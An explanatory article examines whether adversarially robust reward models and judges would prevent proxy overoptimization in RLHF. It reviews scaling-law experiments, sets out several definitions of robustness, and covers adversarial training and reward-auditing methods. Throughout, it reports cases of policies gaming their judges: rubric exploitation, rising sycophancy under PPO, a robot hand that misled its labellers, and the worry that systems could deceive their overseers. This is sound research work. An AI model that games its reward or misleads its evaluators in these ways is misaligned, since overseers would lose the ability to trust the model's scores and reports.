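# Would Adversarially Robust Reward Models and Judges Prevent Proxy Overoptimization?

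## What happens when a learned judge is optimized too hard?

Proxy overoptimization occurs when developers train or select a machine learning system to score well on a stand-in for quality, and keep going after quality has stopped improving. The score still climbs while the outputs get worse. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The problem arises with language models because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or a faithful summary, so developers train a second model to recognize good answers and use its scores to improve the first.

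The failure has two broad explanations. A learned judge may be easy to fool, so that a hard enough search finds odd outputs with undeserved high scores. If so, a judge that nobody could fool would remove the problem. Or the judge may measure the wrong thing, in which case making it harder to fool would not solve the problem.

### Reward models and other judges

The usual setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect people's preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them, and then adjust the language model, called the policy, so that its answers earn higher rewards. Lambert describes the reward as at best a proxy for what developers want, which is why the last step can optimize it too hard.

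A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Its training data are comparisons: a labeller sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The standard way to get from picks to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, in which the chance that a labeller prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used it to train a reward model on human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The training loss, averaged over all comparisons, is

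loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀) )

Here r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, y₁ is the answer the labeller chose, y₀ is the one the labeller rejected, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, the labeller is equally likely to pick either. A score gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that the labeller picks the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2 to an 88% chance. Training raises the scores of chosen answers relative to those of rejected ones.

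Developers can also use a general language model as the grader. They show it two answers and ask which is better, or they give it a rubric, which is a list of criteria for the prompt, and use the weighted share of criteria it marks as met. This is convenient for open-ended tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the answer, but the grader's biases affect the score. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models such a grader's score as the sum of the true reward, random noise and a bias term, which includes a tendency to favor long or flattering answers. The word "judge" covers reward models, classifiers and language models with a grading prompt.

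### Two ways to optimize, and a measure of distance

The simplest way to optimize against a judge is best-of-n. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the policy's weights unchanged. In reinforcement learning (RL), an algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses the judge's scores to update the weights after each round, making high-scoring answers more likely. Over thousands of rounds, the policy can end up writing things it would almost never have written at the start.

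The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the optimized policy has moved from the original. It is calculated by dividing an answer's probability under the optimized policy by its probability under the original, taking the logarithm, and averaging over many answers from the optimized policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero for an unchanged policy and log 10, or about 2.3 nats, for one that now gives only answers from what used to be its top tenth, each ten times as likely as before. Many RL set-ups subtract a penalty proportional to the divergence from the reward. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that this penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

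For best-of-n there is a convenient formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With n = 1,000 this gives about 5.9 nats, and with n = 60,000 about 10, so each tenfold increase in samples adds only about 2.3 nats. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the formula is an upper bound and showed that it is close to the exact value when the policy is unlikely to produce the same answer twice among the n. In their counterexample, a policy with two equally likely outputs can never move more than log 2, about 0.69 nats, however many samples one draws, while the formula grows without limit. Long free-text answers rarely repeat, so the formula is usually good enough for them.

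### The gold-model experiment

Researchers had often seen overoptimization before 2022, but measuring it properly takes a great many human labels, because someone has to check the real quality of the outputs at each stage of optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this expense by replacing the human labellers with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores counted as the true quality of the outputs.

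The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues held back a tenth of these pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models on the rest, in sizes from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell.

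Two short formulas fit the gold curves well. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence, and set the gold score of the starting policy to zero. Then

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

RL: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α is how fast optimization produces gains and β is how fast those gains shrink. Both depend on the proxy, and each method has its own fitted values. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data only up to n = 1,000, then found that it accurately predicted new results up to n = 60,000. The RL formula is less reliable near the start, where it has an infinite slope that no real training run could have.

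In a made-up example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score on the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, with a value of α²/(4β) = 1.25. Halving β to 0.1 doubles both, moving the peak to d = 5 and raising its value to 2.5.

| Distance d | KL (nats) | Gold score, β = 0.2 | Gold score, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.88 |
| 5 | 25 | 0 | 2.5 (peak) |
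| 10 | 100 | −10 | 0 |

With a smaller β, the peak moves out to d = 5 and doubles in height. At that distance, the policy with the worse proxy has lost everything it gained. The policy with the better proxy eventually loses its gains too, but at a larger distance.

The delay can still matter a lot in practice. By the best-of-n formula, reaching a KL of 6.25 nats takes about 1,400 samples per prompt, and reaching 25 nats takes around 200 billion. Nobody draws 200 billion samples, so a developer who used only best-of-n with the better proxy would never see the decline. RL lacks this protection because it can move much farther from the initial policy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports simulated training runs in which the first round of RL went past 200 nats, and beyond that point the gold score dropped below zero. For any β above zero, the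 RL curve also peaks at a finite distance, d = e^(α/β − 1), so lowering β moves the peak exponentially farther out but doesn't remove it.

Some of the other findings bear on how a developer could limit overoptimization. β fell smoothly and predictably as proxies got larger. In the RL runs, Gao and colleagues could hold α fixed across all proxy sizes, so the whole benefit of a larger reward model came from a smaller β, which meant the gold score eroded more slowly. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. A KL penalty worked like early stopping in that it did not raise the gold score the policy could reach at a given KL, although Gao and colleagues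 warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

KL was a poor measure for comparing RL with best-of-n, because RL needed far more KL for the same gain. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and RL reached a somewhat higher peak.

The experiment treats the gold model's scores as the truth, so it cannot measure any gap between what labellers choose and what people really want. Gao and colleagues name this as its main limitation. Their curves show how a proxy diverges from its labeller, and a labeller that is wrong from the start would be a further problem.

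### Overoptimization in recent training

The effect also appears in newer models than the GPT-3 models in which Gao and colleagues measured it. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the rubric grader. Every 20 steps, they had the training judge and a stronger judge from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the policy's answers on a separate medical benchmark. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell much more steeply, dropping about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

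The stronger judge is also a language model and might be wrong. Yang and colleagues answer that a constant bias in either judge would shift its whole curve up or down but could not make one curve fall while the other rises. This argument is reasonable, but as they acknowledge, it does not cover a judge whose errors change with the policy's style. They also report that the policy's answers became more uniform and template-like late in training, which fits a policy that has found shortcuts to satisfying the rubric.

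A judge that is more accurate on a test set does not always train a better policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared language-model judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer straight away, on creative writing. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold evaluator on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight matched set-ups, the policy trained against the non-reasoning judge reached the higher peak. In one run with a reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating fell from 803 to 501 by the end. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not explain the results, and a small check with a different evaluator was inconclusive. Still, the results are a reason not to choose a judge by its accuracy on ordinary examples, since optimization soon leads the policy to produce text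 unlike them.

Wolf and colleagues reduced overoptimization by repeating the whole cycle four times, each time collecting new gold labels on the latest policy's answers. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed, but a small amount of overoptimization remained at the end. All of these experiments used small open models and a learned gold standard, so although they show that the effect persists, they are a weak guide to its size in the training of the largest models.

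### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Gao and colleagues interpret the decline of β in larger reward models as "smooth improvements in model robustness". "Robustness" has several meanings, and the best-developed one comes from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs found by search that a model gets wrong but the people who supply its labels would get right. Gao and colleagues note that researchers have found such inputs for all kinds of neural networks.

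Image classifiers give the clearest case. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a cat. The classifier is a differentiable function of the pixels, so anyone with access to its weights can compute whether making each pixel slightly brighter would raise or lower the score for "dog". They can then shift every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score and repeat this a few dozen times, never moving any pixel more than 8 steps from its original value on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. The picture still looks like a cat to a person, but an ordinary classifier will now typically label it a dog with high confidence. Such tiny changes can have this effect because a modest colour photograph holds about 150,000 numbers and all the changes push the score the same way. If we replace the photograph with an answer and the classifier with a reward model, the procedure begins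 to look like what a policy does in RLHF.

The standard defence is adversarial training. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the examples as they come. Adversarial training minimizes the average of the worst loss within reach of each example:

minimize over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in Δ of loss( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

Here f_θ is the classifier with weights θ, x is an image, y is its correct label, and Δ is the set of allowed perturbations, such as all changes of at most 8 brightness steps per pixel. In practice, the developer takes a batch of images, searches for the perturbations that most increase the current classifier's loss, and trains on the perturbed images with their original labels. The developer then repeats the process because the new weights have new weak spots. The search only approximates the true maximum, so the classifier learns to resist the attacks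 that the search can find. The training objective doesn't cover perturbations outside Δ.

The recipe also depends on knowing the right label for the perturbed input. With small changes to pixels, the original label still applies, since a cat with slightly altered pixels is still a cat. A policy under optimization changes more than that, and may write an answer unlike any in the training data. Somebody then has to decide how good that answer is before the reward model can learn from it.

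## What does it mean for a judge to be robust?

Labellers can misjudge unfamiliar answers, so an answer can get an undeserved high score either because the labellers were wrong or because the judge failed to predict their ratings. People use "robust" to mean protection against either problem, and sometimes to mean a property that protects against neither.

### Splitting the error

It helps to give each quantity a letter. V is an output's true value, meaning how good it really is by the standard the designers care about. H is the label standard, the average verdict the labelling process would give on the output if asked. J is the judge's score. Then

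V − J = (V − H) + (H − J)

This holds for any values of V, H and J because H cancels. The term V − H is the labellers' error, and H − J is the judge's error in predicting the labellers.

Suppose a medical answer cites a study that does not exist. On a ten-point scale, the designers would give the answer a 2 if they knew. Labellers with no time to look up the citation give it a 6 on average, and the judge, a reward model that has learned that labellers like citations, gives it a 9. The judge overrates the answer by 7 points. Four of those points come from the labellers' error, so a judge that predicted the labellers perfectly would still rate the answer 4 points too high.

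H covers every possible output, including those nobody has labelled. It also depends on how the labelling works. If the labellers had an hour and a search engine, H would fall towards 2 and V would stay the same.

Gao and colleagues make the same distinction when they discuss the limits of their gold-model experiment, in which V − H is zero by construction. One of their examples is a robotic hand that misled labellers by learning from their feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

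These subtractions are meaningful only if the scores are on a common scale, which reward models do not have by default. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged, and the constant can differ between prompts. Gao and colleagues therefore shift each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averages zero. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, rescale theirs to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. True value has no natural unit either, so "within 0.1 of V" assumes a chosen scale.

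### Value robustness

The most demanding sense is value robustness, which requires J to stay within a small error ε of V on every output the optimizer can reach. (This name, like "label robustness" and "perturbation robustness", is only for convenience. Researchers mostly just write "robustness".) Best-of-n can reach only the n answers drawn, while RL can reach anything that training could lead the policy to write.

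Value robustness limits how much true value an optimizer can lose by maximizing the judge's score. Let a be the reachable output with the highest judge score, and b the one with the highest true value.

V(a) ≥ J(a) − ε, because the judge overrates a by at most ε

J(a) ≥ J(b), because a has the highest score

J(b) ≥ V(b) − ε, because the judge underrates b by at most ε

Together these give V(a) ≥ V(b) − 2ε, so the output the judge scores highest is at most 2ε worse than the best one available. With ε = 0.1, the loss is at most 0.2. No tighter bound holds in general, because a judge that overrates one output by 0.1 and underrates another by 0.1 can score them equally when their true values differ by 0.2.

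The same argument works for averages over a policy's outputs, and it limits the decline in true value that defines proxy overoptimization. If the average judge score rises between two points in training, the average true value cannot have fallen by more than 2ε, however long the training ran or however far the policy moved.

This is a strong guarantee, but it follows almost directly from the definition. Developers already wanted a judge that is close to the truth on everything an optimizer might find, and they have no simple way to check that they have one because nobody can observe V directly. The condition is also stronger than best-of-n requires. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so a judge that doubled every true value would still pick the right answers, even though many of its scores would be far from V.

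Some researchers measure robustness by its results instead. Bukharin and colleagues write that the only known reliable way to quantify a reward model's robustness is to see how long RLHF can run before the policy starts exploiting flaws in the judge, which they call reward hacking. This is a sensible measure for a developer, but if "robust" just means "slow to be overoptimized", then the claim that robust judges resist overoptimization is true by definition and doesn't explain why they resist it.

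### Label robustness

A judge has label robustness if J stays within ε of H on every reachable output. This is a more practical target, because developers can check it by sending outputs to the labellers. To get from H to V, let η be the largest gap between the two on any reachable output. The judge's distance from true value is then at most ε + η, and putting this in place of ε in the earlier proof gives

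loss of true value ≤ 2(ε + η)

With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.1, the loss is at most 0.4. In the medical example, the labellers were wrong by 4 points, and with η = 4 the bound becomes 8.2 on a ten-point scale, which guarantees very little. Reducing ε to zero would lower the bound only to 8.

The size of η depends on the labellers' worst error, which may be much larger than their typical one. An optimizer working against a label-robust judge in effect searches for outputs that labellers would rate highly, and these include the ones they overrate most. A stronger optimizer can reach more outputs, so η can grow even if the labellers stay the same. Errors can do harm only if they differ between outputs. If labellers overrated every answer by exactly 4 points, their ranking would still be correct.

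Experiments that attack reward models usually test label robustness, even when they describe the target as human values. Bukharin and colleagues count an attack as successful if it produces two answers that the reward model and a "gold" reward rank in opposite orders. They mean the gold reward to capture human values, but in practice they use a larger reward model, human judges or other language models. A reward model that passed this test would agree with those graders, so it could share their mistakes.

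### Perturbation robustness

Perturbation robustness, the sense closest to the work on image classifiers, means that a judge's score barely changes under a defined set of small edits. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) defines the robustness of reward models this way, as consistent scores when an input changes form but keeps its meaning. Its 28 transformations include paraphrases, typos and extra spaces around punctuation. Wrapping an answer in quotation marks keeps its meaning but arguably makes its style worse, so Wu and colleagues apply such changes to both answers in a pair and check whether the judge still prefers the same one.

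Perturbation robustness does not involve V or H at all. A judge that gave every answer a 7 would be perfectly stable and completely useless. Wu and colleagues make the same point, and their training loss has a separate term for each property:

loss = (J(x, y) − s)² + α(J(x, y) − J(x, y′))²

Here s is the score in the training data, y′ is a paraphrase of answer y, and α, usually 10, controls how much stability counts. A judge that gave every answer the same score would make the second term zero. Only the first term fits the judge to the labels, and only on the answers in the training set.

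Real judges can also be stable and wrong. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had vision-language models rate robot recordings from 1 to 5 for progress on a task. They kept each recording fixed and reworded the task. When they swapped in synonyms, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same recording both a failing and a passing score in only 5% of cases, but its ratings were off by about 1 point on average. Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate, with an average error of 0.68, but gave contradictory scores in 27% of cases.

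Stability near the training data also promises little far away from it. Suppose J is within ε of V at some labelled output, and neither J nor V can change by more than L per unit of distance. At a distance r from that output, J may have risen by Lr while V fell by Lr, so the error can be as large as

ε + 2Lr

With ε = 0.1, L = 1 and r = 5, the possible error is 10.1, about a hundred times the error at the labelled output. At r = 0.05, it is 0.2. Making the judge smoother removes at most half of the growth, because V could still change with distance even if J did not. In that case, the possible error at r = 5 would be 5.1.

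Labelling outputs close to the ones the policy now produces reduces the error because it makes r smaller. This may be part of why Wolf and colleagues saw less overoptimization when they collected new labels after each round of training.

Distance is also awkward to define for text. "Take two tablets" and "take twenty tablets" differ by one word, but their true values are very different. A judge that barely responded to any one-word edit would score them about the same. The allowed edits therefore have to preserve meaning, but a policy in training can also make changes that alter it.

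Bukharin and colleagues compared small edits with a wider search on the same kind of reward model. They counted an attack as successful only if it found an answer that the reward model scored above average for its prompt but the gold model scored far below average. TextFooler, an older attack that replaces words with synonyms, failed on all 128 prompts. A policy they trained with RL to find such answers succeeded on every test prompt. The comparison is not entirely fair, because TextFooler was designed for weaker classifiers. Still, a developer who had tested only synonym replacements would have thought this reward model far safer than it was.

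Perturbation robustness still has some value. Jeung and colleagues also had judges choose the best of 20 recordings, using the most extensive rewordings of the task. Three of the judges had almost the same average error, so the main measured difference between them was how often they gave contradictory scores.

| Judge | Average error | Contradictory scores | True progress of chosen recording |
|---|---|---|---|
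| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.97 | 61% | 3.22 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.02 | 30% | 3.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.97 | 16% | 3.98 |

Random choice would have given 3.16, and a perfect judge 4.56. A specialized reward model had less than half of Claude's average error, but the recordings it chose averaged 3.96, no better than Claude's. This may be because much of Claude's error was a roughly constant offset, which would not affect how it ranked the recordings.

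Wu and colleagues found a benefit for language models too. Outputs chosen with their paraphrase-trained reward model won up to 59% of comparisons against outputs chosen with an ordinary one. This figure calls for some caution because the language model that judged the comparisons had also written the training paraphrases. Both results also come from mild optimization. Wu and colleagues used best-of-64, or about 3.2 nats of KL divergence, and Jeung and colleagues chose from existing recordings. Neither result is much evidence about a policy that can keep moving away from the data.

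### Why a small average error is not enough

Value and label robustness both require a small error on every reachable output. Developers usually measure the average error on a test set, and keeping that small is a weaker requirement. A very large error hardly affects the average if the output is rare enough, but optimization can make rare outputs common.

Suppose a policy almost always writes answers with a true value of 0.9, which the judge scores correctly. One answer in 10,000 is junk with a true value of 0, but the judge gives it a 1. The judge's average squared error is only 0.0001, yet best-of-n picks a junk answer whenever one is among the n samples.

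| Answers drawn (n) | Chance of picking junk | Average judge score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| 50,000 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The judge is the same in every row, but as the search gets larger, an error that no ordinary test set would reveal gradually becomes the usual result.

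Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* Let m be the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) of the judge's scores on the original policy's answers. However small m is, in some cases best-of-n loses roughly m√n of true value compared with a good alternative policy, up to the maximum the scale allows.

A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. An error of size s on one answer in n adds s²/n to the average squared error, so if that average is m², s can be as large as m√n. A search that draws n answers will include an answer with this error about 63% of the time. With m = 0.01, the error can be 0.1 in a search over 100 answers and 1 in a search over 10,000. The 2ε bound doesn't depend on n because ε limits the error on every answer, including rare ones.

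Choosing n more carefully, or replacing best-of-n with a better method, does not fully solve the problem. Huang and colleagues also proved that any method relying on such a judge loses at least ¼m√C in some cases, where C measures how much more likely the better policy's answers are under that policy than under the original one. If m = 0.01 and C = 1,600, the loss in those cases is at least 0.1. These are worst cases, and an actual judge's errors may be less harmful, but a low average error does not guarantee this.

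Experiments suggest that the location of the errors matters. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on data with different fractions of the labels flipped, then treated each one in turn as the gold standard for the other nine. More accurate proxies generally produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO, but proxies of similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. For PPO, accuracy predicted results better when the test pairs included answers that the gold model ranked near the top, which are the kind a strongly optimized policy ends up producing.

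Gao and colleagues had guessed that two reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on, and found weak evidence for this. The two findings are compatible if reward models trained in the same way tend to make mistakes in similar places. Average error would then be a fair guide to robustness when comparing judges from the same family, but a poor one when comparing judges from different families.

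Whether a robust judge would prevent proxy overoptimization depends on what "robust" means. A value-robust judge would prevent it by definition, apart from a possible loss of 2ε. A label-robust judge would prevent it only if the labellers' own errors stay small on every output the optimizer can reach. Perturbation robustness alone would not prevent it, because a policy can change its outputs by much more than the small edits that the judge has learned to ignore.

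## Why think the failure is adversarial vulnerability?

Researchers who blame overoptimization on adversarial vulnerability treat the policy as an attacker and the judge as its target. Their argument has four premises:

1. Training a policy on a judge's score is a search for outputs that the judge scores highly.
2. Every known learned judge gives high scores to some bad outputs.
3. A strong enough search finds those outputs.
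4. A judge that gave no bad output a high score would leave the search nothing to exploit.

If all four hold, a robust judge would prevent proxy overoptimization.

### Support for the premises

Training is a search for high scores. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) describes the policy in RLHF as an adversary that exploits the reward model's limited robustness. The policy can do this without intending to cheat, because RL makes high-scoring answers more likely whether or not they deserved their scores.

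The claim that every learned judge has weak spots is based on experience, and no number of tests could prove it. *HARVE* (2026) assembled 1,203 pairs of answers, each containing a good answer and an answer that showed one of 13 patterns of reward hacking. It tested eight reward models and found severe failures on particular categories. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) reports that language-model judges also give high scores to some answers with no content.

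There is direct evidence that training finds such errors. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GPT-4o mini as the rubric grader. Every 25 steps, they asked three stronger models whether the answers really met the criteria that the grader had newly begun to mark as met. The share of this new credit that all three rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. In the most common kind of error, the grader accepted an answer that supplied only one of the two things a criterion required.

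The last premise holds almost by definition for a value-robust judge. But adversarial training can only bring a judge closer to the labellers' judgments. For most of their attacks on reward models, for instance, Tamber and colleagues count a success when an edited version of the answer labellers rejected outscores the answer labellers chose. Removing every such error would make a judge label-robust, but the argument would then also need the premise that labellers rarely overrate the outputs a policy can reach.

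### From adversarial rewards to robust proxies

The idea of a reward that resists its optimizer goes back at least to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda for the field. In it, Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a powerful agent looks for ways to get reward, while a fixed reward function cannot respond. They suggested making the reward function an agent too, which would explore the environment for situations that the trained system claimed were high-reward but a person would label as low. They compared this to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fakes and another learns to spot them. The checking agent would have to be more powerful than the system it checked, and they did not work out how to ensure this.

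Amodei and colleagues also suggested ordinary adversarial training for learned rewards, but they warned that it could address only a subset of reward hacking. They listed several other causes, including rewards for things that only correlate with success. For example, if a cleaning robot usually uses more bleach when it cleans more, its designers might reward it for using bleach. The robot can then earn reward by pouring bleach down the drain. A perfectly accurate bleach meter would not prevent this, because the robot really did use the bleach.

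*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) made the link to learned reward models more explicit, naming vulnerability to adversarial inputs as one potential source of "reward gaming". Leike and colleagues also noted that an agent acting in the world cannot feed its reward model any input it likes, because it has to bring about the misleading observations in its environment. A robot, for example, may have no way to produce the exact camera image that would fool its reward model. This limit gives much less protection when the policy is a language model, because the reward model receives the policy's text directly. Leike and colleagues thought better reward models could solve reward gaming in principle, but considered uncertainty about whether this would work in practice possibly the greatest weakness of their approach.

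Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) made this idea a research goal in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, writing that models encoding proxies must become more robust to optimizers, meaning more adversarially robust. If one neural network defines a learned utility function and another is trained to maximize it, the training can push the second toward the first one's errors, much as an attacker searches for adversarial examples. They recommended regularly testing learned reward functions for loopholes. They also wanted robustness research to move beyond tiny perturbations to visible changes and attacks the defender has not seen, which are closer to what a policy can do to a reward model.

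Hendrycks and colleagues did not expect robustness to be enough. They treated the difficulty of specifying human values as a separate problem, and gave clicks and watch time as examples of measures that are easy to collect but can work against people's wellbeing. They also called for monitoring when a proxy is based on human approval, because a system can win approval by deceiving people.

A recent system comes close to the 2016 proposal. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a "Hacker" model to earn high scores from a fixed reward model while avoiding detection by an "Auditor". The Auditor is a classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability A that an answer is genuine. They then froze the Auditor and trained an ordinary policy on

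gated reward = J × A^γ

where γ controls how severely suspicion cuts the reward. With γ = 1, an answer that the reward model scores at 8 and the Auditor considers 25% likely to be genuine earns only 2.

Beigi and colleagues tested this on sycophancy, the tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user disagrees. Ordinary PPO raised the sycophancy rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 34.1% to 67.6%. With the Auditor, the rate was 36.4%, and helpfulness was almost the same as under ordinary PPO. This is encouraging, but the Auditor's examples of genuine answers had passed checks against task-specific measures of the truth, and a general-purpose judge might not have such examples. The improvement may therefore come partly from better information as well as from the contest with the Hacker.

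### Which alignment methods reward exploitation?

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, extended the argument beyond reward models in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Many proposals for making an AI system safe use a helper model to train or check the main one. If the main system can exploit the helper, the proposal may fail. FAR.AI rated five kinds of method on the main system's ability and incentive to exploit its helper.

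| Method | Ability to exploit helper | Incentive to exploit helper | Risk of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

These ratings are subjective, but the reasoning behind them is useful. In RLHF, fooling the helper raises the score that training maximizes. The same is true of most scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise work they could not check alone, such as by having two models debate before a judge. Imitation learning trains a model to match human demonstrations, so there is no judge's score to inflate. However, it also limits the model to roughly human performance.

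Iterated distillation and amplification is meant to overcome that limit by letting an imitator ask copies of itself questions. The imitator has a reason to avoid questions that would make its copies fail, although it may be in a good position to find them. Auditing tools check a model without training it, but if developers adjust the training and try again whenever a model fails its audit, they are in effect optimizing against the tool.

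FAR.AI's case that helpers will be exploitable rests partly on image classifiers, which remained vulnerable after nearly a decade of work on defences, and partly on the board game Go. Its researchers trained an adversary that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in 97% of games, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. They had expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit because they are designed to withstand opponents. The result shows that a system can be superhuman on average and still lose to an attacker trained with far less computing power, but it is little evidence of how often reward models fail, since a Go program doesn't judge text.

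An overseer that keeps learning has a chance to recover, because people can label the policy's new outputs and correct the reward model, much as Wolf and colleagues did in simulation. FAR.AI worries that the policy may find new exploits faster than people can correct them, or learn to trick the people themselves. FAR.AI also doubted that robust helpers would arrive in time, giving a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI becomes powerful enough to transform society.

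*Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, a 2024 FAR.AI study of attacks on language-model classifiers, argues more modestly that better robustness would help mitigate reward hacking, because a "student" model in training puts adversarial pressure on the "teacher" model that scores it. It also describes robustness as necessary but not sufficient for safe deployment in environments with adversaries, a statement that concerns outside attackers as well as reward hacking. Neither statement claims that a robust judge would prevent overoptimization.

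### Objections to the last premise

Even a very good judge can leave something to exploit. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected score can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that if policies can mix behaviours in any proportion, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if either the proxy or the true reward is constant.

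For example, suppose a policy can give three answers, and the judge scores two correctly but slightly overrates the third.

| Answer | True value | Judge score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 6 |
| C | 10 | 10 |

The judge ranks the answers correctly, but switching from a policy that gives C 55% of the time and A 45% of the time to one that always gives B raises the average judge score from 5.5 to 6 and lowers the average true value from 5.5 to 5. That loss of 0.5 is well within the 2ε limit, which is 2 here because the judge's largest error is 1. An optimizer that continued to the highest score would end up at C, the best answer. So the theorem rules out a guarantee that true value never falls, but a guarantee that any fall is small remains possible.

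In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) instead attribute reward hacking to compressing many human concerns into a simple score and then optimizing that score hard. They call this the "Proxy Compression Hypothesis." After compression, very different outputs can get the same score. For example, a judge that checks only the final answer may score a valid proof and a fabricated one the same, and the policy will tend to produce whichever is easier.

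This hypothesis overlaps with the vulnerability argument. If labellers would notice the fabricated proof, a judge that misses it is failing to predict their labels, and label robustness would require fixing that error. The two diagnoses differ when labellers also lack the information needed to notice it, for example because they see only the final answer.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) offers another rival view, arguing that what matters is the proxy's accuracy in the high-value region, where good answers concentrate. This fits Wen and colleagues' finding that pairs including top-ranked answers better predicted the results of PPO. But accuracy on good answers is not enough if the judge also gives top scores to rare bad answers.

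A second comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues is the most direct recent evidence against the last premise. They trained a policy against GPT-OSS-120B, a grader that agreed with the stronger models on about 92% of criteria. Strong judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy, but those without it preferred the original model. The trained policy's answers were more complete but worse on factual correctness, conciseness and relevance. The rubric mostly rewarded answers for including things, so a policy could meet its criteria without fooling the grader and still get worse. The judges without a rubric may have their own biases, and Mahmoud and colleagues limit the conclusion to their setting. Still, making the grader harder to fool would not add the criteria missing from the rubric.

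### What the argument predicts

If vulnerability is the main cause, a more robust judge should delay the fall in true quality, which corresponds to a smaller β in the formulas of Gao and colleagues. Results from the two graders used by Mahmoud and colleagues roughly fit this prediction. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained against GPT-4o mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained against GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end. However, GPT-OSS-120B was also more accurate on ordinary answers, and almost any account of overoptimization predicts that a more accurate proxy will delay the decline. A convincing test would have to change the judge's robustness while keeping its ordinary accuracy about the same.

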